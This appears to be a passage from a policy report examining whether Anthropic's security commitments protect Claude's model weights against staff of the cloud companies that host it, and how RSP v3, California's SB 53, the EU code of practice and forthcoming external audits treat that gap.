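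Habryka answered that, under the broad reading, Anthropic could send unencrypted weights to the chief executives of rival companies without breaching its policy, as long as they promised not to use them. The example is extreme, but it shows how much of Anthropic's commitment that reading would remove.

The readings also exclude different numbers of people. The people Habryka had asked took "sophisticated insiders" to mean about 50 to 100 people, while he estimated that Karnofsky's definition covers 2,000 to 3,000. Both figures are guesses. Anthropic can vet and watch a hundred of its own employees, but it has little control over thousands of people who work for other companies.

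Karnofsky then wrote that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights. Even after asking around, he was not sure why the policy referred to access to systems. Few of a cloud provider's staff have authorised access to the weights, so, as Habryka pointed out, this reading would bring most of them back within the promise.

| Meaning of "sophisticated insider" | A provider's technician acting alone | A team that a provider's executive sends |
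|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own staff with access to the systems (Habryka) | Not excluded, though the list does not mention hosts' staff | Covered, as a corporate espionage team |
| Anyone with access to the systems (the policy's wording, applied to partners) | Excluded | Excluded |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky's later account) | Not excluded | Excluded only if the people involved have that permission |

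Anthropic might also have relied on its exemption for about ten highly capable non-state groups. Habryka thought the exemption was unlikely to apply, because the theft would not need zero-days and because far more than ten organisations are as capable as Amazon and Google. His second point is reasonable, but the first is less certain, because the exemption depends on what a group can do and Google employs a team, Project Zero, to find zero-days.

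Habryka was 75 per cent confident that a neutral judge would prefer his reading. The wording seems to favour him, though "systems that process model weights" is a good description of where a cloud technician works. Karnofsky was still not convinced that his reading was the unusual one.

Clinton's statement that the required protections extend to cloud environments was about where ASL-3 applies. According to Anthropic's 2025 report, partners must have equivalent controls, including multi-person code review, audit logs, access approval and protections against insiders. The report also lists attacks on cloud providers among the threats the company considered. Anthropic evidently expects its hosts to guard against their own rogue staff, but applying ASL-3 in cloud environments does not by itself guarantee protection against the people who run them.

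Anthropic's security commitments don't establish whether the theft would work, because the company may have strong protection against people they exclude or weak protection against people they cover. In the exchange with Habryka, Karnofsky noted that Anthropic could still consider a theft by someone outside the standard's scope a security incident.

The exclusion is at most weak evidence that Anthropic could not stop such people. When it announced ASL-3, Anthropic said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders, which suggests it was not yet satisfied with those defences. But the reason it gave for the exclusion was about harm. Karnofsky was mainly worried about terrorists acting alone or in small groups, and did not think theft by a cloud company would add noticeably to that risk at the time.

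### The policy now in force

Karnofsky said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the wording, and wrote that the existing version's level of detail was probably a mistake. Anthropic released a complete rewrite in February 2026 that removed most of that detail (Anthropic, 2026). Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026).

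Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not list which attackers are in and out of scope, define "insider", or mention the staff of companies that host Claude. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. Only the 2025 documents describe which attackers those protections are for, and they remain ambiguous.

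In the policy, Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. For the same models, it recommends precautions against "opportunistic theft" and a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams could not use stolen weights to cause a catastrophe. This is close to Karnofsky's view of the threat. Such an argument would not cover a cloud company that wants to catch up with a rival, because the company is not a small team and presumably is not planning a catastrophe.

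Anthropic recommends stricter security for more capable models. It thinks developers would probably need security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 for AI that can help a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons, or that can automate AI research. For AI that can automate AI research, it adds that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should get little help in causing a catastrophe, and that a developer would probably need controls on everyone, including its chief executive.

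The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, welcomed this as protection against insider threats. But it is a recommendation about the developer's employees and contractors, and it does not clearly extend to an executive at Microsoft.

Another recommendation could exempt the cloud providers. Anthropic writes that if a credible safety regime bound all the leading companies, they "would not need to be treated as threats to each other's model weights". Google, Microsoft and Amazon would be obvious candidates for such a regime. The argument makes sense if the only concern is catastrophe, because a well-regulated rival might use stolen weights safely, but it doesn't address a developer's concern about losing its main asset.

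Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development activities in one place and use AI to search the logs for concerning behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. These plans cover its internal development, so the logs would not record a technician opening a server in another company's data centre.

The current policy does not settle the argument. It no longer contains the sentence that Habryka accused Anthropic of breaking, which was also the clearest public statement of which attackers Anthropic had promised to stop.

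### What an outsider can check

Instead of setting detailed standards, the policy requires a Risk Report every three to six months, which must describe the security measures in use and how well they work. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on model weight security. Anthropic must either keep to the measures it has described or report noteworthy changes, so readers may learn if protection has weakened.

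Details about hosting are among the most likely to be missing from the public version. Anthropic may remove material to honour contracts with other companies, protect trade secrets or avoid helping attackers, and all three reasons could apply to an agreement with Google or Amazon. It must disclose that each redaction exists. Anthropic also redacts its public safety roadmap, which it says is partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections. This is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot judge how strong those protections are.

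At least 200 Anthropic employees receive the full report. Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. Anthropic must get an outside review if a report covers a model past the research threshold and its redactions would stop readers from judging its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review at other times.

Anthropic's outside reviewers see almost everything in the report and publish their opinion of it. They might notice if it didn't address cloud providers convincingly. But Anthropic selects them for their experience in testing models for dangerous abilities, which is a different skill from inspecting servers, and the policy gives them the report to review but no access to a data centre. In a separate yearly check, an outside firm examines only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

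OpenAI also depends on other companies' data centres. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for access limits, supplier checks and regular external security audits for models it rates as highly capable. These are general principles, with no list of attackers like Anthropic's. This avoids disputes over what "insider" means, but it also gives outsiders fewer specific commitments to hold the company to.

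The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security levels from SL2 to SL4 on RAND's scale, with SL4 for models that could automate AI research. Third-party hosting is a smaller problem for Google DeepMind because Gemini runs mostly on Google's own machines, where the technicians and executives work for the company that owns the weights. The framework covers Google's models, so it does not commit Google to protecting the copies of Claude that it hosts for Anthropic.

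### California's law

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised transfer "by internal or external parties". Companies' own safety frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53 and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. This may be why the California law leaves so much to the companies.

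That wording avoids the dispute between Habryka and Karnofsky, since a technician at Amazon must fall into one of its two categories. However, the law sets no minimum level of protection. A developer must describe its practices truthfully and follow them, but it can omit details to protect its trade secrets or security. A framework could therefore comply without mentioning cloud staff.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. A theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. If a cloud provider copied Claude's weights and used them for research, Anthropic would probably not have to report it under this rule, even if it found out. The reports are exempt from public records requests, and the state publishes only anonymised yearly summaries.

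The law also protects whistleblowers, but only the developer's own employees who work on safety risks. A data centre technician who received a suspicious order would have to rely on other laws.

### The European code

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure, which would include rented data centres. The EU's code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Developers that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, and these must include insiders.

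The code is more specific than SB 53 about the measures. It calls for background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, access to unreleased weights. It also calls for restricted entry to data centres with regular inspections, and for confidential computing where appropriate. A developer may use other measures that achieve the same purpose.

A cloud provider's technicians could well count as people who might reasonably obtain access, but the code does not specify whether a hosting company's employees are the developer's contractors. Its measures on building security and confidential computing would help against these technicians either way. Background checks and entry rules would do much less against an order from the provider's management, because the provider runs those controls.

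The code also has a stronger rule on reporting. A developer must normally tell the authorities about a serious security breach, including the copying of weights, within five days of learning of it, even if no one has been hurt. Because the code places this duty on the developer, reporting still depends on the developer finding out about the breach, which the provider would know about first.

Developers send their full frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office. The public gets at most a summary, which omits anything that would weaken security or reveal sensitive business information. European officials may therefore know much more than the public about how Claude's hosts protect it.

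### The auditors due by the end of 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed American legislation that would include testing and auditing of frontier developers. He also wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators might be able to see how Anthropic checks its cloud providers, but not what happens inside the providers.

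Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The agreement follows from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

Google and SpaceX both sell computing power to Anthropic, so an audit of either company could in principle examine how that company protects a customer's weights. Amazon and Microsoft are not among the six. An auditor working for Anthropic could read its contracts with them and test the systems Anthropic controls, but would need their permission to inspect their buildings or entry records.

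Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. They could require a check on hosting and could also require the companies to publish the results. Until then, it is unclear whether any audit will cover a provider's staff.

The auditors will also have little established practice to follow. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked the field's most important tasks. Protocols for auditing the security of AI companies came seventh, confidential computing fourth, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. Three of the paper's authors work at Irregular, which sells such audits, and the paper discloses this conflict of interest. The ranking still suggests that much about what makes a good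 audit remained to be defined in the year the six companies promised to have one.
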